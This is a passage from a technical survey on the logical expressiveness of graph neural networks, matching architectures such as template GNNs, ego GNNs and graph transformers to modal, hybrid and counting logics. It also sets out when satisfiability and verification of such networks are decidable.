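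For most of these architectures, theorists know only the separation power. They usually state it as a place in the *Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy*, a sequence of tests k-WL for k = 1, 2, 3, …, where k-WL colours tuples of k nodes. "At least as powerful as 2-WL" means that for any two graphs that 2-WL separates, some network of the architecture separates them too. This does not determine what a single network can compute on graphs of every size.

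### The usual recipe and its weak step

Luo and Virtema observe that many uniform results since that of Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues follow one recipe:

1. Define a version of colour refinement in which each node collects the same information as in the network. Nodes with equal colours then have equal vectors.
2. Show that each network has a limit c beyond which exact counts do not affect its answer. Only finitely many colours then matter.
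3. Add a quantifier for the new kind of information to modal logic, and write a formula for each of these colours. The network's classifier is a finite disjunction of such formulas.
4. For the converse, build a network with one coordinate for each subformula.

The recipe usually fails at step 2, because a network that adds up vectors may have no such limit on counts. For AC-GNNs, Otto's theorem guarantees a limit whenever the classifier is first-order. Linear orders show that this guarantee does not extend to networks with a readout. One can then cap the counts inside the network, as Cuenca Grau and colleagues do with bounded GNNs, allow infinitely long formulas, or prove a result only about separating graphs. Separation needs no limit common to all graphs, because for two given finite graphs any c larger than the counts that occur in them is enough.

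### Templates

Luo and Virtema's *template GNNs* send messages through small patterns instead of edges. A *template* is a small graph with a root, which specifies for each pair of nodes whether they must share an edge, must not share one, or may do either. An *embedding* of the template at a node v maps its nodes to different nodes of the input graph, with the root at v, so that these conditions hold. In each layer, v computes one message per embedding from the vectors of the nodes in it, aggregates the messages, and combines the result with its own vector.

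The matching logic, *graded template modal logic*, has a quantifier ⟨T⟩≥k for each template T. The formula ⟨T⟩≥k (φ₁, …, φₙ) is true at a node x if at least k embeddings of T rooted at x map the first non-root node of T to a node where φ₁ is true, the second to a node where φ₂ is true, and so on. If T is a single edge, this is the quantifier of graded modal logic (GML).

Let △ be the triangle template, with root r and two other nodes s and t. "x lies on a triangle" is ⟨△⟩≥1 (⊤, ⊤), where ⊤ is always true. On an undirected graph each triangle gives two embeddings, since s and t can swap places, so "x lies on at least three triangles" is ⟨△⟩≥6 (⊤, ⊤). The formula ⟨△⟩≥1 (Red, Blue) means that x forms a triangle with a red and a blue node. A network computes it in one layer. Each embedding sends f(red(s) + blue(t) − 1), where f is truncated ReLU and red and blue are the 0-or-1 entries for the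 colours, and x adds up the messages and caps the total at 1. On the five-node graph from the start, where a, b and c form a triangle, d and e form a tail, and only c is blue, this gives:

| Node | Places for (s, t) | Messages | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (b, c) and (c, b) | 1 and 0 | yes |
| b | (a, c) and (c, a) | 1 and 0 | yes |
| c | (a, b) and (b, a) | 0 and 0 | no |
| d, e | none | none | no |

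Luo and Virtema prove that for any finite set of templates, the bounded networks compute exactly the classifiers that the logic defines, without restricting to a background logic. The theorem of Cuenca Grau and colleagues about C2 is the case with two templates, an edge and a non-edge.

The proof has a small gap for templates with a symmetry, such as a root with two interchangeable neighbours. The definition requires a message to stay the same when these neighbours swap places, but a message that tests whether the first is red and the second blue changes. Adding up the test for both arrangements repairs this, but doubles every count, so the threshold doubles too.

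The theorem applies to *k-hop subgraph GNNs*, in which each node sees everything within k steps, if the graphs have bounded degree. Luo and Virtema also say that it applies to these networks directly, but the theorem assumes finitely many templates, and without a degree bound the networks need infinitely many, one for every rooted graph of radius k.

For unbounded networks the match fails, even among first-order classifiers. Luo and Virtema derive this from the linear-order result for networks with a readout. The match also fails for templates that cover only a node's surroundings. Suppose a network uses the edge and the triangle, and a green node x is adjacent to every node of a graph that encodes a linear order by coloured paths. Then x can collect the vectors of all these nodes, as a readout would. The network can also verify that x is adjacent to all of them, by checking that each neighbour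 of x has exactly one green neighbour and forms as many triangles with that green neighbour as it has other neighbours. So some network recognises these graphs, and the property is first-order, but the argument that rules out a C2 formula for linear orders also rules out a formula with these two templates.

### Marking one node at a time

Another way to find triangles is to mark a node and check whether a message returns to it after three steps. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) builds an architecture on this idea. A *hierarchical ego GNN* of depth 0 is an ordinary GNN. One of depth d has an inner network of depth d − 1 and an outer ordinary GNN. For every node v, it runs the inner network on a copy of the graph in which only v has an extra mark, and appends the result at v to v's vector. The outer GNN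 then runs on these longer vectors.

For triangles, the inner network can start with 1 at the marked node and 0 elsewhere, and let every node replace its number by the sum over its neighbours three times. On the five-node graph:

| Marked node | Round | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 3 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
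| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **0** | 2 |

Only the marked node's final number is used. It is the number of three-step walks that start and end at that node, which is twice the number of triangles containing it. Node a gets 2 and node d gets 0.

The corresponding logic is *graded hybrid logic*, which extends GML with an operator ↓x that gives the current node the name x. The formula

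↓x. ◇◇◇x

means "call this node x; some walk of three steps leads back to x". Names can also be nested. If φ is the triangle formula, then ↓x. ◇(φ ∧ ◇(φ ∧ ◇(φ ∧ x))) uses two levels, since the variable in φ gets its own name inside the scope of the outer one.

Soeteman and ten Cate prove that networks of depth d separate the same pairs of nodes as formulas with names nested d deep. Each formula has a single network, using sums and ReLU, that captures it on all graphs. Conversely, they translate each network into a formula that agrees with it on all graphs whose degree is below a fixed bound. Molecules have bounded degree, so the networks and formulas match fully on them. The translation uses the degree bound only to keep the number of possible vectors finite, so it also works on all graphs if the aggregation functions are bounded.

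They list uniform expressibility on unrestricted graphs as open. For first-order classifiers, with all depths taken together, a short argument settles it:

1. The network's answer at v depends only on the nodes within some distance r of v, where r depends on the network.
2. If the network captures a first-order formula φ(x), the truth value of φ therefore stays the same when its quantifiers range only over nodes within r steps of x.
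3. Hybrid logic can express such a quantifier. It names the starting node x, returns to x whenever a new quantifier comes up, takes up to r steps from there, and names the node it reaches. To check E(y, z), it walks to y and tests whether z is a neighbour. On undirected graphs a walk of at most 2r steps leads from any of these nodes to any other.

The first-order classifiers that hierarchical ego GNNs capture are exactly those expressible in graded hybrid logic. The argument nests about as many names as φ has quantifiers, so it does not settle the question for any fixed nesting depth.

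A network of depth d may send on the order of n^(d+2) messages on a graph with n nodes, or about a billion for n = 1,000 and d = 1, although sparse graphs need far fewer. Soeteman and ten Cate reduce this number by running the inner network only on the nodes within a fixed radius of the marked one. They tested this version on ZINC-12k, a set of molecules with a chemical property to predict. The mean absolute error was 0.149 for depth 1 with radius 3 and 0.140 for depth 2 with radius 3, compared with 0.193 for the GIN architecture and 0.154 for an ordinary GNN that also received the numbers of cycles of length 3 to 10. The formula for this property includes cycle counts, so the task favours networks that can detect cycles. With radius 1, where the network can detect triangles but not longer cycles, the error was 0.191, hardly better than GIN.

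### Identifiers that must not affect the answer

If every node starts with a different number, called its *key*, a network can detect when it reaches the same node again. The network accepts the input if its output is greater than 0, and this answer should depend on the graph, not on the choice of keys. Soeteman and colleagues call a network *key-invariant* if it gives the same answer for every choice of distinct real keys, and they study what such networks can express.

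Ordinary networks with maximum aggregation compute exactly modal logic, so they cannot tell whether a node has one neighbour or two. If nodes have distinct keys, a ReLU network can do this by subtracting the smallest key among the neighbours from the largest. The difference depends on the keys, but it is positive exactly when there are at least two neighbours.

"At least two *red* neighbours" is harder, because the network must ignore the keys of the other neighbours, and no fixed weight can suppress arbitrarily large numbers. Soeteman and colleagues prove that ReLU networks cannot do this, even with the step function added, but networks with the sigmoid can. For example, let s be the sigmoid of a node's key, so that s lies between 0 and 1. Red nodes send (s, 1 − s) and all others send (0, 0). The receiver takes the maximum of each component, adds the two maxima and subtracts 1. Red neighbours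 with s = 0.2 and s = 0.7 give 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. A single red neighbour gives exactly 0, and none gives −1.

Requiring continuous functions limits what networks with keys can express. Suppose a network with maximum aggregation accepts a node with one neighbour. If that neighbour is replaced by two copies with almost the same key, the maximum hardly changes, so by continuity the output stays positive and the network still accepts. No continuous maximum network can therefore express "at most one neighbour". For sums, the corresponding operation unfolds a cycle into a longer one. A ring of six nodes covers a triangle twice, with opposite nodes of the ring mapped to the same node of the triangle. If opposite nodes get almost equal keys, the network computes nearly the same values on both graphs, so a network that accepts the triangle also accepts the ring. Hence no continuous sum network can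 express "x lies on a triangle", even with keys.

A network can sometimes do the reverse, accepting the ring and rejecting the triangle. Soeteman and colleagues give the example of a triangle with one red node u′ and a white node u next to it. The red neighbour of u is also the red node that u can reach in two steps, so the two keys cancel. On a ring of six nodes with two opposite red nodes, the keys belong to different nodes, and their absolute difference is positive. Colour refinement cannot separate these two cases.

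The results depend on the aggregation and on the functions that combine the vectors:

| Aggregation | Combination functions | What key-invariant networks express |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | continuous, output never 0 | exactly modal logic, so keys add nothing |
| maximum | ReLU | more than modal logic, but not "at least two red neighbours" |
| maximum | piecewise linear with jumps | also "x's component looks exactly like this graph", for any given connected graph |
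| maximum | any | only properties in order-invariant first-order logic |
| sum | continuous, output at least 1 or at most 0 | the same as without keys |
| sum | ReLU | only properties in order-invariant first-order logic with counting |
| sum | any | every property that depends only on nodes within a fixed distance |

*Order-invariant* first-order logic may use a linear order on the nodes, as long as the truth value is the same for every order. It cannot define whether a node has an even number of neighbours, so no maximum network can express this property, with or without keys. The class in the bottom row includes properties that no algorithm can decide, so there is no logic to find for it. It is not known whether keys help ReLU networks with sums at all.

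The row for sums with a gap in the output follows from continuity. As all keys shrink towards 0, the output has to stay on its side of the gap, so the network gives the same answer when every key is 0. This argument requires keys that can come arbitrarily close to each other. If distinct keys always differ by at least a fixed amount, as whole numbers do, Soeteman and colleagues show that continuous sum networks with such a gap can express every local property. The negative results for continuous functions therefore depend heavily on the keys being arbitrary real numbers.

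Expressive power in this setting is a poor guide to training results. In the ZINC experiment of Soeteman and ten Cate, GIN had an error of 0.226 with random identifiers and 0.193 without them.

### Tuples of nodes

A *k-GNN* computes a vector for every group of k nodes, and the test behind it refines colours of tuples. In 2-WL, a pair (x, y) starts with a colour that records the colours of x and y and whether they are equal or share an edge. Each round updates this colour using, for every node z, the edges among x, y and z and the current colours of the pairs (z, y) and (x, z). After one round, the colour of a pair records how many neighbours x and y have in common. Two adjacent nodes have one common neighbour in a triangle and none in a ring of six, so 2-WL separates the ring from the two triangles.

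Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that k-WL separates the same graphs as first-order logic with counting quantifiers and k + 1 variables. Soeteman and ten Cate report that k-GNNs have the separation power of (k − 1)-WL, and hence of this logic with k variables. A 3-GNN on 1,000 nodes needs a billion vectors and about a trillion messages per layer. Hierarchical ego GNNs of depth d store at most about n² vectors on n nodes. They separate no more than (d + 1)-WL, but they do separate some pairs that d-WL cannot.

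These results all concern separation. Steps 3 and 4 of the recipe pose no obvious difficulty for tuples, since each tuple can have a coordinate for each subformula. But step 2 fails even at the lowest level, because ACR-GNNs express first-order properties outside C2.

Topological neural networks pass messages between *cells*, which can be nodes, edges, or faces such as the rings of a molecule. Two edges count as neighbours if they share a node or lie on the same face. A message between them also carries the vector of the cell they share, so each cell aggregates over pairs of cells. Akbari, Souza and Garg (2026), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks*, match a refinement of k-tuples of cells with a logic that has k + 2 variables and a quantifier "at least N pairs (x, y) satisfy…". Their theorem characterises which pairs of inputs the networks can separate, although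 the abstract presents the question as which yes-or-no classifiers they can represent.

### Attention over the whole graph

In a *graph transformer*, each node v computes a weighted average of vectors over all nodes u of the graph. The weight of u depends on a score computed from the vectors of u and v. With *soft attention*, the weights are proportional to e raised to the score. A pure graph transformer does not use the edges. A *GPS-network* combines attention with ordinary message passing in each layer.

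*Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2025) proves a uniform theorem for these models. With real numbers, the first-order classifiers that GPS-networks with sums over neighbours express are exactly those of GML with the extra quantifier "some node in the graph satisfies φ". The extra quantifier cannot count, because a GPS-network computes the same vectors on a graph as on two copies of it side by side. In the two copies, every weight halves and every vector occurs twice, so the averages stay the same, and so do the sums over neighbours. A GPS-network therefore gives the same answer for one isolated red node as for two, and cannot express "at least two red nodes". It can express "at least half of all nodes are red", which is not first-order, because if all scores are 0, every weight is 1/n and the average of the 0-or-1 entry for red is the share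 of red nodes.

Among first-order classifiers, GPS-networks thus lie strictly between AC-GNNs and ACR-GNNs. Ahvonen and colleagues leave open whether every GPS-network has an equivalent ACR-GNN when classifiers beyond first-order logic are included. Some GPS-networks with soft attention have no equivalent ACR-GNN with ReLU and sums. Consider graphs with a red node, its k white neighbours and m isolated blue nodes. A GPS-network can use each node's number of neighbours as its attention score. The red node then has weight e^k and each blue node has weight 1, up to a common factor. Averaging +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for white gives a positive number exactly when e^k > m. For k = 5, e^k is about 148.4, so the network accepts m = 148 and rejects m = 149. In an ACR-GNN, every entry of these nodes' feature vectors is a polynomial in k and m on each linear piece of ReLU. When m is close to e^k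 and k is large, the highest power of m decides the sign of each polynomial. The ACR-GNN therefore gives the same answer for the whole numbers m just below and just above e^k.

Floating-point arithmetic changes what these networks can express, because networks that add floats in increasing order are bounded. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that GPS-networks with floats match GML with "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy φ", and this result covers every classifier. The networks lose relative counting but gain absolute counting, which relies on *underflow*, the rounding of very small numbers to 0. Suppose ℓ nodes satisfy φ and attention gives each the weight 1/ℓ. To test whether ℓ is at least 4, the network multiplies 1/ℓ by 2μ, where μ is the smallest positive float. For ℓ = 3 the product is 2μ/3, which rounds to μ. For ℓ = 4 it is μ/2, which rounds to 0.

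Training probably wouldn't find this trick. On graphs of ordinary size, a float network can still compare proportions, much as a real-valued one does. The theorems also leave out positional encodings, which most graph transformers in use have. These are extra inputs that tell a node where it sits in the graph. For floats, Ahvonen and colleagues note that one can treat the encodings as additional colours in the logic.

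### What a Presburger logic would have to count

Template GNNs, hierarchical ego GNNs and ordinary GNNs all sum over unbounded numbers of messages, but only ordinary GNNs have a published exact match with a Presburger logic, which is between GNNs with capped activation functions and MP2. Luo and Virtema list finding such a match for template GNNs as an open problem, and Soeteman and ten Cate do the same for hierarchical ego GNNs.

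For templates, the logic would have to compare numbers of embeddings. Writing #△[φ, ψ] for the number of embeddings of the triangle at x with φ true at s and ψ true at t, the condition

#△[Red, Red] − #△[Blue, Blue] ≥ 1

means that x forms more triangles with two red nodes than with two blue ones. The proof for MP2 appears to carry over if the activation functions are capped and all weights and messages are rational. Finitely many vectors at the nodes give finitely many possible messages, so the spectrum stays finite by the same argument, and each vector in it has a formula that counts embeddings by the vectors of their nodes.

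Marking works similarly. The logic would combine names with Presburger quantifiers over neighbours, and could say, for example,

↓x. ( #y[E(x, y) ∧ ◇◇x] − #y[E(x, y) ∧ ¬◇◇x] ≥ 1 )

where ◇◇x is evaluated at y. The formula means that more than half of x's neighbours form a triangle with x.

The averages in attention, like means over neighbours, can make the spectrum infinite even with a cap. The example with e^k and m also shows that a logic for soft attention would have to compare one count with the exponential of another, which no linear condition can do. Networks with real keys have infinitely many possible vectors from the start. With ReLU, no exact logic of this kind is known even when the only template is an edge.

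| Networks | Logic | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| template GNNs | graded template modal logic | equal separation; full match if counting is bounded; no match in general for unbounded networks, even among first-order classifiers |
| hierarchical ego GNNs | graded hybrid logic | equal separation at each depth; full match on graphs of bounded degree; match among first-order classifiers for all depths together |
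| GNNs with keys, maximum | modal logic, or order-invariant first-order logic | full match with modal logic for continuous functions that never output 0; otherwise bounds |
| GNNs with keys, sum | order-invariant first-order logic with counting | upper bound for ReLU; with arbitrary functions, all local properties |
| k-GNNs | first-order logic with counting and k variables | equal separation |
| topological networks on k-tuples | counting logic with pairs and k + 2 variables | equal separation |
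| GPS-networks, real numbers | GML with "some node in the graph" | match among first-order classifiers |
| GPS-networks, floats | GML with "at least k nodes in the graph" | full match |

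## Which questions about a network can an algorithm decide?

Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, gives an example of a property one might want to guarantee: a network never accepts a red node with more than three blue neighbours. Testing can find a violation, but it can't cover all graphs. An exact logic offers another way. If the network uses sums, capped activation functions and rational weights, it has an equivalent MP2 formula ψ, and it violates the property exactly when the formula

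ψ(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ #y[E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y)] ≥ 4

is true at some node of some graph. An algorithm that decides this for every such formula would check the network on all graphs at once.

### Two problems

Benedikt and colleagues call a network *satisfiable* if it accepts some node of some graph, and *universally satisfiable* if it accepts every node of some graph. A network for "x is red and has a blue neighbour" is satisfiable but not universally satisfiable, because it rejects the blue neighbour.

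Two networks are equivalent if they accept the same nodes in every graph. Deciding equivalence is much like deciding satisfiability. We can combine two networks by running them side by side and adding a few layers that accept a node exactly when their answers differ. The two networks are then equivalent exactly when the combined network is unsatisfiable. Conversely, a network is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects every node. Universal satisfiability has a more complicated form, because it asks whether there is a graph in which the network accepts every node.

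### The results

The results use the complexity classes NP, NEXP and PSPACE. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. NEXP allows exponential length and time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is in the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Every known algorithm for a problem complete for any of these classes takes exponential time or longer in the worst case.

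Benedikt and colleagues obtained these results for directed graphs, with sums and rational weights throughout:

| Activation functions | Layers sum over | Satisfiability | Universal satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| capped | outgoing neighbours | decidable | decidable |
| capped | neighbours in both directions | decidable | decidable |
| capped | outgoing neighbours, and all nodes | open | open |
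| capped | neighbours in both directions, and all nodes | undecidable | undecidable |
| ReLU | outgoing neighbours | NEXP-complete | open |
| ReLU | neighbours in both directions | undecidable | undecidable |
| ReLU | all nodes, with either kind of neighbour | undecidable | undecidable |

For truncated ReLU, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete in the first two rows. Both this problem and the NEXP-complete problem for ReLU become NP-complete if the number of layers is fixed. The undecidability result for capped functions already holds for truncated ReLU. On undirected graphs, the answers are the same as in the rows for both directions.

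Nunn and colleagues independently proved PSPACE-completeness for truncated ReLU networks with integer weights.

### Guessing a tree one branch at a time

A network without a readout gives the same answer at a node as at the root of the node's unravelling. A satisfiable network with L layers therefore accepts the root of some tree with at most L levels below the root. This tree can be too large to store, but the algorithm of Benedikt and colleagues holds only one branch of it in memory at a time.

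The algorithm describes each node by its *history*, the list of its vectors in all the layers that can still affect the root. With truncated ReLU, every entry is a fraction that takes polynomially many digits to write, so a history fits in polynomial memory, although there are exponentially many possible histories.

A node in the tree may have a huge number of children, but it receives only sums over them, so only the number of children with each history matters. These numbers must satisfy one linear condition for each entry of the node's own history. As in the translation to MP2, the condition is an equation if the entry is strictly between 0 and 1, and an inequality if it is 0 or 1. There are exponentially many unknowns, one for each possible history, but only polynomially many conditions.

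By a theorem on whole-number solutions, if such a system of t conditions with coefficients of size at most M has a solution, it has one with at most roughly t·log(tM) non-zero unknowns, each with polynomially many digits.

For example, suppose a node has ten children with the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, ..., 1.0. Using truncated ReLU f, the node computes two entries, f(sum of the values − 5) = f(5.5 − 5) = 0.5 and f(number of children / 20) = f(10 / 20) = 0.5. Five children with the value 1.0 and five with the value 0.1 have the same sum and number, so two kinds of children can replace ten kinds without changing the node's history or anything above it in the tree.

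The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Guess a history for the root that ends in acceptance.
2. At each node, guess a colour, a polynomial number of histories for its children, and how many children have each history.
3. For each of these histories, check a single child by repeating steps 2 to 4, then reuse the memory for the next one.
4. Compute the node's history from its colour, its parent's history and the guesses about its children, and compare it with the history guessed for the node.

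The recursion is at most L levels deep, and each level needs polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm can replace the guesses with a systematic search that also uses polynomial memory. If L is fixed, the guesses for the whole tree have polynomial length, so the problem is in NP.

The lower bound comes from modal logic, whose satisfiability problem is PSPACE-hard and whose formulas translate into networks of polynomial size. With the number of layers fixed at two, the problem is NP-hard even on graphs without edges. A node can have several colours, which represent the true variables of a propositional formula. The first layer evaluates each clause, such as "p or not q or r", as f(p + (1 − q) + r), and the second checks that all clauses are true. The network is satisfiable exactly when the propositional formula is.

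The tree method does not work for universal satisfiability because a condition such as "has exactly two neighbours" can hold at every node of a ring but not at every node of a finite tree. Benedikt and colleagues instead express the condition "every node satisfies ψ" in a larger logic with Presburger quantifiers, which Bednarczyk and colleagues had proved decidable.

### How edges multiply

The proof of undecidability for networks with a readout uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

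Every equation breaks down into simpler equations of the forms p = 1, p = a + b and p = a · b. For example, xy = z + 1 becomes w = x · y, w = z + u and u = 1. Each variable gets its own colour, and the number of nodes with that colour stands for its value. An MP2 formula then has to force these numbers to satisfy these equations.

For p = a · b, with the colours P, A and B, the formula makes two demands:

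- Every A-node x has as many edges to P-nodes as there are B-nodes in the graph: #y[E(x, y) ∧ P(y)] − #y[B(y)] = 0.
- Every P-node x receives exactly one edge from an A-node: #y[E(y, x) ∧ A(y)] = 1.

Each of the a A-nodes sends b edges to P-nodes, so there are a · b such edges. Each of the p P-nodes receives exactly one, so there are also p such edges, which gives p = a · b. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, the six edges need six different P-nodes. With only five, some P-node would receive more than one edge.

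Addition works the same way, except that every A-node and every B-node sends exactly one edge. With several equations, each gets its own copy of the coloured nodes, and the formula requires each variable to have the same number of nodes in every copy. The statement "every node satisfies φ" is the MP2 condition #y[¬φ(y)] = 0.

The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the equations have a solution, and it translates into a truncated ReLU network. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. When the equations have a solution, the formula is true at every node of the graph that encodes the solution, so universal satisfiability is undecidable too.

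The first demand compares a number of edges with a number of nodes in the whole graph, so a single layer has to sum both over neighbours and over all nodes. Sälzer reports that the problem becomes decidable again for truncated ReLU networks if each layer computes only one of these sums. This restriction matters because the cap on values prevents a node from storing an arbitrarily large count in one layer and comparing it with another count in the next.

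### Multiplication with ReLU

A ReLU network can use a readout to store the number r of red nodes at every node. A second readout then sums r over all n nodes, which gives r · n. This is why a readout makes the problem undecidable for ReLU even if messages travel along edges in only one direction.

Without a readout, the value of a variable is the number of a root's children with the corresponding colour. For p = a · b, the network checks that b of the root's children are marked and that the number of specially coloured children of each marked child is a. The root then adds up these counts and compares the total with p. A marked child receives the number a from the root through its incoming edge, and the network also checks that each child has only one incoming edge.

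If messages travel only from the end of an edge to its start, a child receives no information from its parent, so its possible histories are the same wherever it is attached. A node can receive any finite sum of these histories. Benedikt and colleagues therefore write the possible histories of the network as a polynomial-size formula in Presburger arithmetic with the Kleene star, with one level of star nesting per layer. Satisfiability of these formulas is NEXP-complete, and NP-complete when the nesting depth is fixed.

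### The cells marked open

Short arguments settle all three open cells.

An algorithm can decide whether an MP2 formula with whole-graph counts is satisfiable if the formula refers only to outgoing edges. The type of a node is the set of subformulas true at it. Because these formulas cannot detect incoming edges, each node's outgoing edges can be chosen without affecting any other node. The only restriction is that a node cannot point to more nodes of a type than the graph contains. Whether a suitable graph exists therefore depends only on the number of nodes of each type and the number of edges that a node of each type sends to every type. The conditions on these numbers are all linear, so the question can be stated in Presburger arithmetic, which is decidable. Universal satisfiability adds the condition that no node has a type in which the formula is false.

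So both cells for capped functions are decidable. The argument also shows that the product construction needs incoming edges. Without them, the formula can make each A-node send b edges to P-nodes, but it cannot stop all the A-nodes from pointing to the same b P-nodes.

For truncated ReLU, satisfiability in this case is NEXP-complete. The upper bound follows by using histories instead of types. For the lower bound, Schwarzentruber states in his lecture notes that satisfiability for K#, the close relative of MP2, is NEXP-complete on directed graphs when the logic can also count over the whole graph. Its formulas translate into networks of polynomial size, so the lower bound carries over.

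The last cell, universal satisfiability for ReLU networks that read only outgoing edges, is undecidable. The proof is a small change to the one Benedikt and colleagues give for networks that read edges in both directions. They encode the run of a *two-counter machine*, a program with two whole-number counters that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another instruction if it is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts.

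In the encoding, each step of the run is a node, coloured by the current instruction, with an edge to the next step. Its other outgoing neighbours include as many nodes of colour C₁ as the value of the first counter, and as many of colour C₂ as the value of the second. A two-hop quantifier compares the counters of one step with those of the next. Every node other than a start node must have an edge to a start node, so every suitable graph contains a complete run from the beginning. Because the graph is finite, such a run could avoid halting only by looping back to an earlier step. Benedikt and colleagues exclude loops by limiting each step to one incoming edge.

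The modified proof adds a third counter that goes up by 1 in every step, so no two steps can be the same node. The run therefore has to end, and the proof needs no condition on incoming edges. The rest of the proof uses only outgoing edges, so a ReLU network can check the encoding at every node, and the network is universally satisfiable exactly when the program halts.

### Bounded degree and limited precision

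Sälzer and Lange (2023) studied a wider range of questions, such as whether the output at certain nodes can take a particular value. They proved that some of these are undecidable but can become decidable if the number of neighbours is bounded, even if nodes carry arbitrary rational numbers instead of colours. Sälzer (2026) showed that satisfiability with such a bound is NEXP-complete, even if no node has more than three neighbours and the network uses truncated ReLU. With colours instead of rational numbers, the same problem is in PSPACE.

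GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea of the proof, which relies on a single rational number being able to hold the whole tape of a Turing machine. If the machine has eight symbols, numbered 1 to 8, the tape on one side of the head can be written as a decimal such as 0.32111…, where 1 stands for a blank. To remove the first symbol, the network multiplies by 10 and subtracts 3, which gives 0.2111…. If it subtracted 2 instead, it would get 1.2111…, which is outside the range from 1/9 to 8/9 where all valid tapes lie. Linear conditions can therefore check a step of the machine.

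A binary tree then checks a long run. Each node's label holds the first and last configuration of a stretch of the run, and its two children do the same for the two halves of that stretch. Each leaf checks a single step, and each inner node checks that its children's halves fit together. Each layer of the network passes errors one level up the tree, toward the root, so a network with about 20 layers can check a run of 2²⁰ steps, about a million.

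Limited precision, like a cap, leaves a network with finitely many possible vectors. According to Sälzer, satisfiability of such *quantized* networks on directed graphs is PSPACE-complete without a readout and NEXP-complete with one. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove the NEXP-completeness result in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, and show that the problem is NP-complete if the graph may have at most a given number N of nodes, with N written in unary. Sälzer also cites a translation of monotonic ReLU networks with sum and maximum aggregation into a database query language, which makes their satisfiability decidable.

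### Checking trained networks

For a network with truncated ReLU and no readout, an algorithm can in theory decide whether a property holds on graphs of every size. If the property fails, the algorithm finds a tree that violates it. But the computation can be very hard. Suppose a network has two layers with 64 entries each, and all its weights are multiples of 1/2²⁴. Each entry then takes about 24 bits in the first layer and 48 in the second, so a history takes about 64 · 24 + 64 · 48 = 4,608 bits. A computer can easily store this, but in the worst case it has to search through roughly 2⁴⁶⁰⁸ possibilities.

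Many trained networks use ReLU on undirected graphs, where satisfiability is undecidable. A program that tries all graphs one after another will still eventually find a violation if one exists, and it may be possible to prove that a particular network is safe, but no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe network. This result assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding makes the question decidable in principle, but not easy.

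The algorithm may correctly return a tree in which some node has a million neighbours, but such a tree is no use to someone who wants to classify molecules. Benedikt and colleagues note that one can add conditions on the input graphs, as long as a decidable logic can express them. Local MP2 can express that no node within L steps of x has more than four neighbours, but not that x lies on a ring of six atoms.

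The experiments of Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that a straightforward implementation is far from practical. They encoded the network and the unknown graph as constraints for a general-purpose solver, and verification time rose dramatically when the graph grew from one node to two. Each additional node adds unknowns for its features, sums and activations, and every ReLU adds a case distinction. They write that an efficient encoding would be a substantial contribution in itself.

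An easier question, about the network's *robustness*, is whether small changes to one given graph can change its answer. If the changes only add or remove a limited number of edges, there are finitely many graphs to check, so the question is decidable for any network whose output a computer can calculate exactly, including ReLU networks with a readout. Lu, Tan and Benedikt studied this problem in a 2026 conference paper on verifying robustness through lightweight satisfiability tests.
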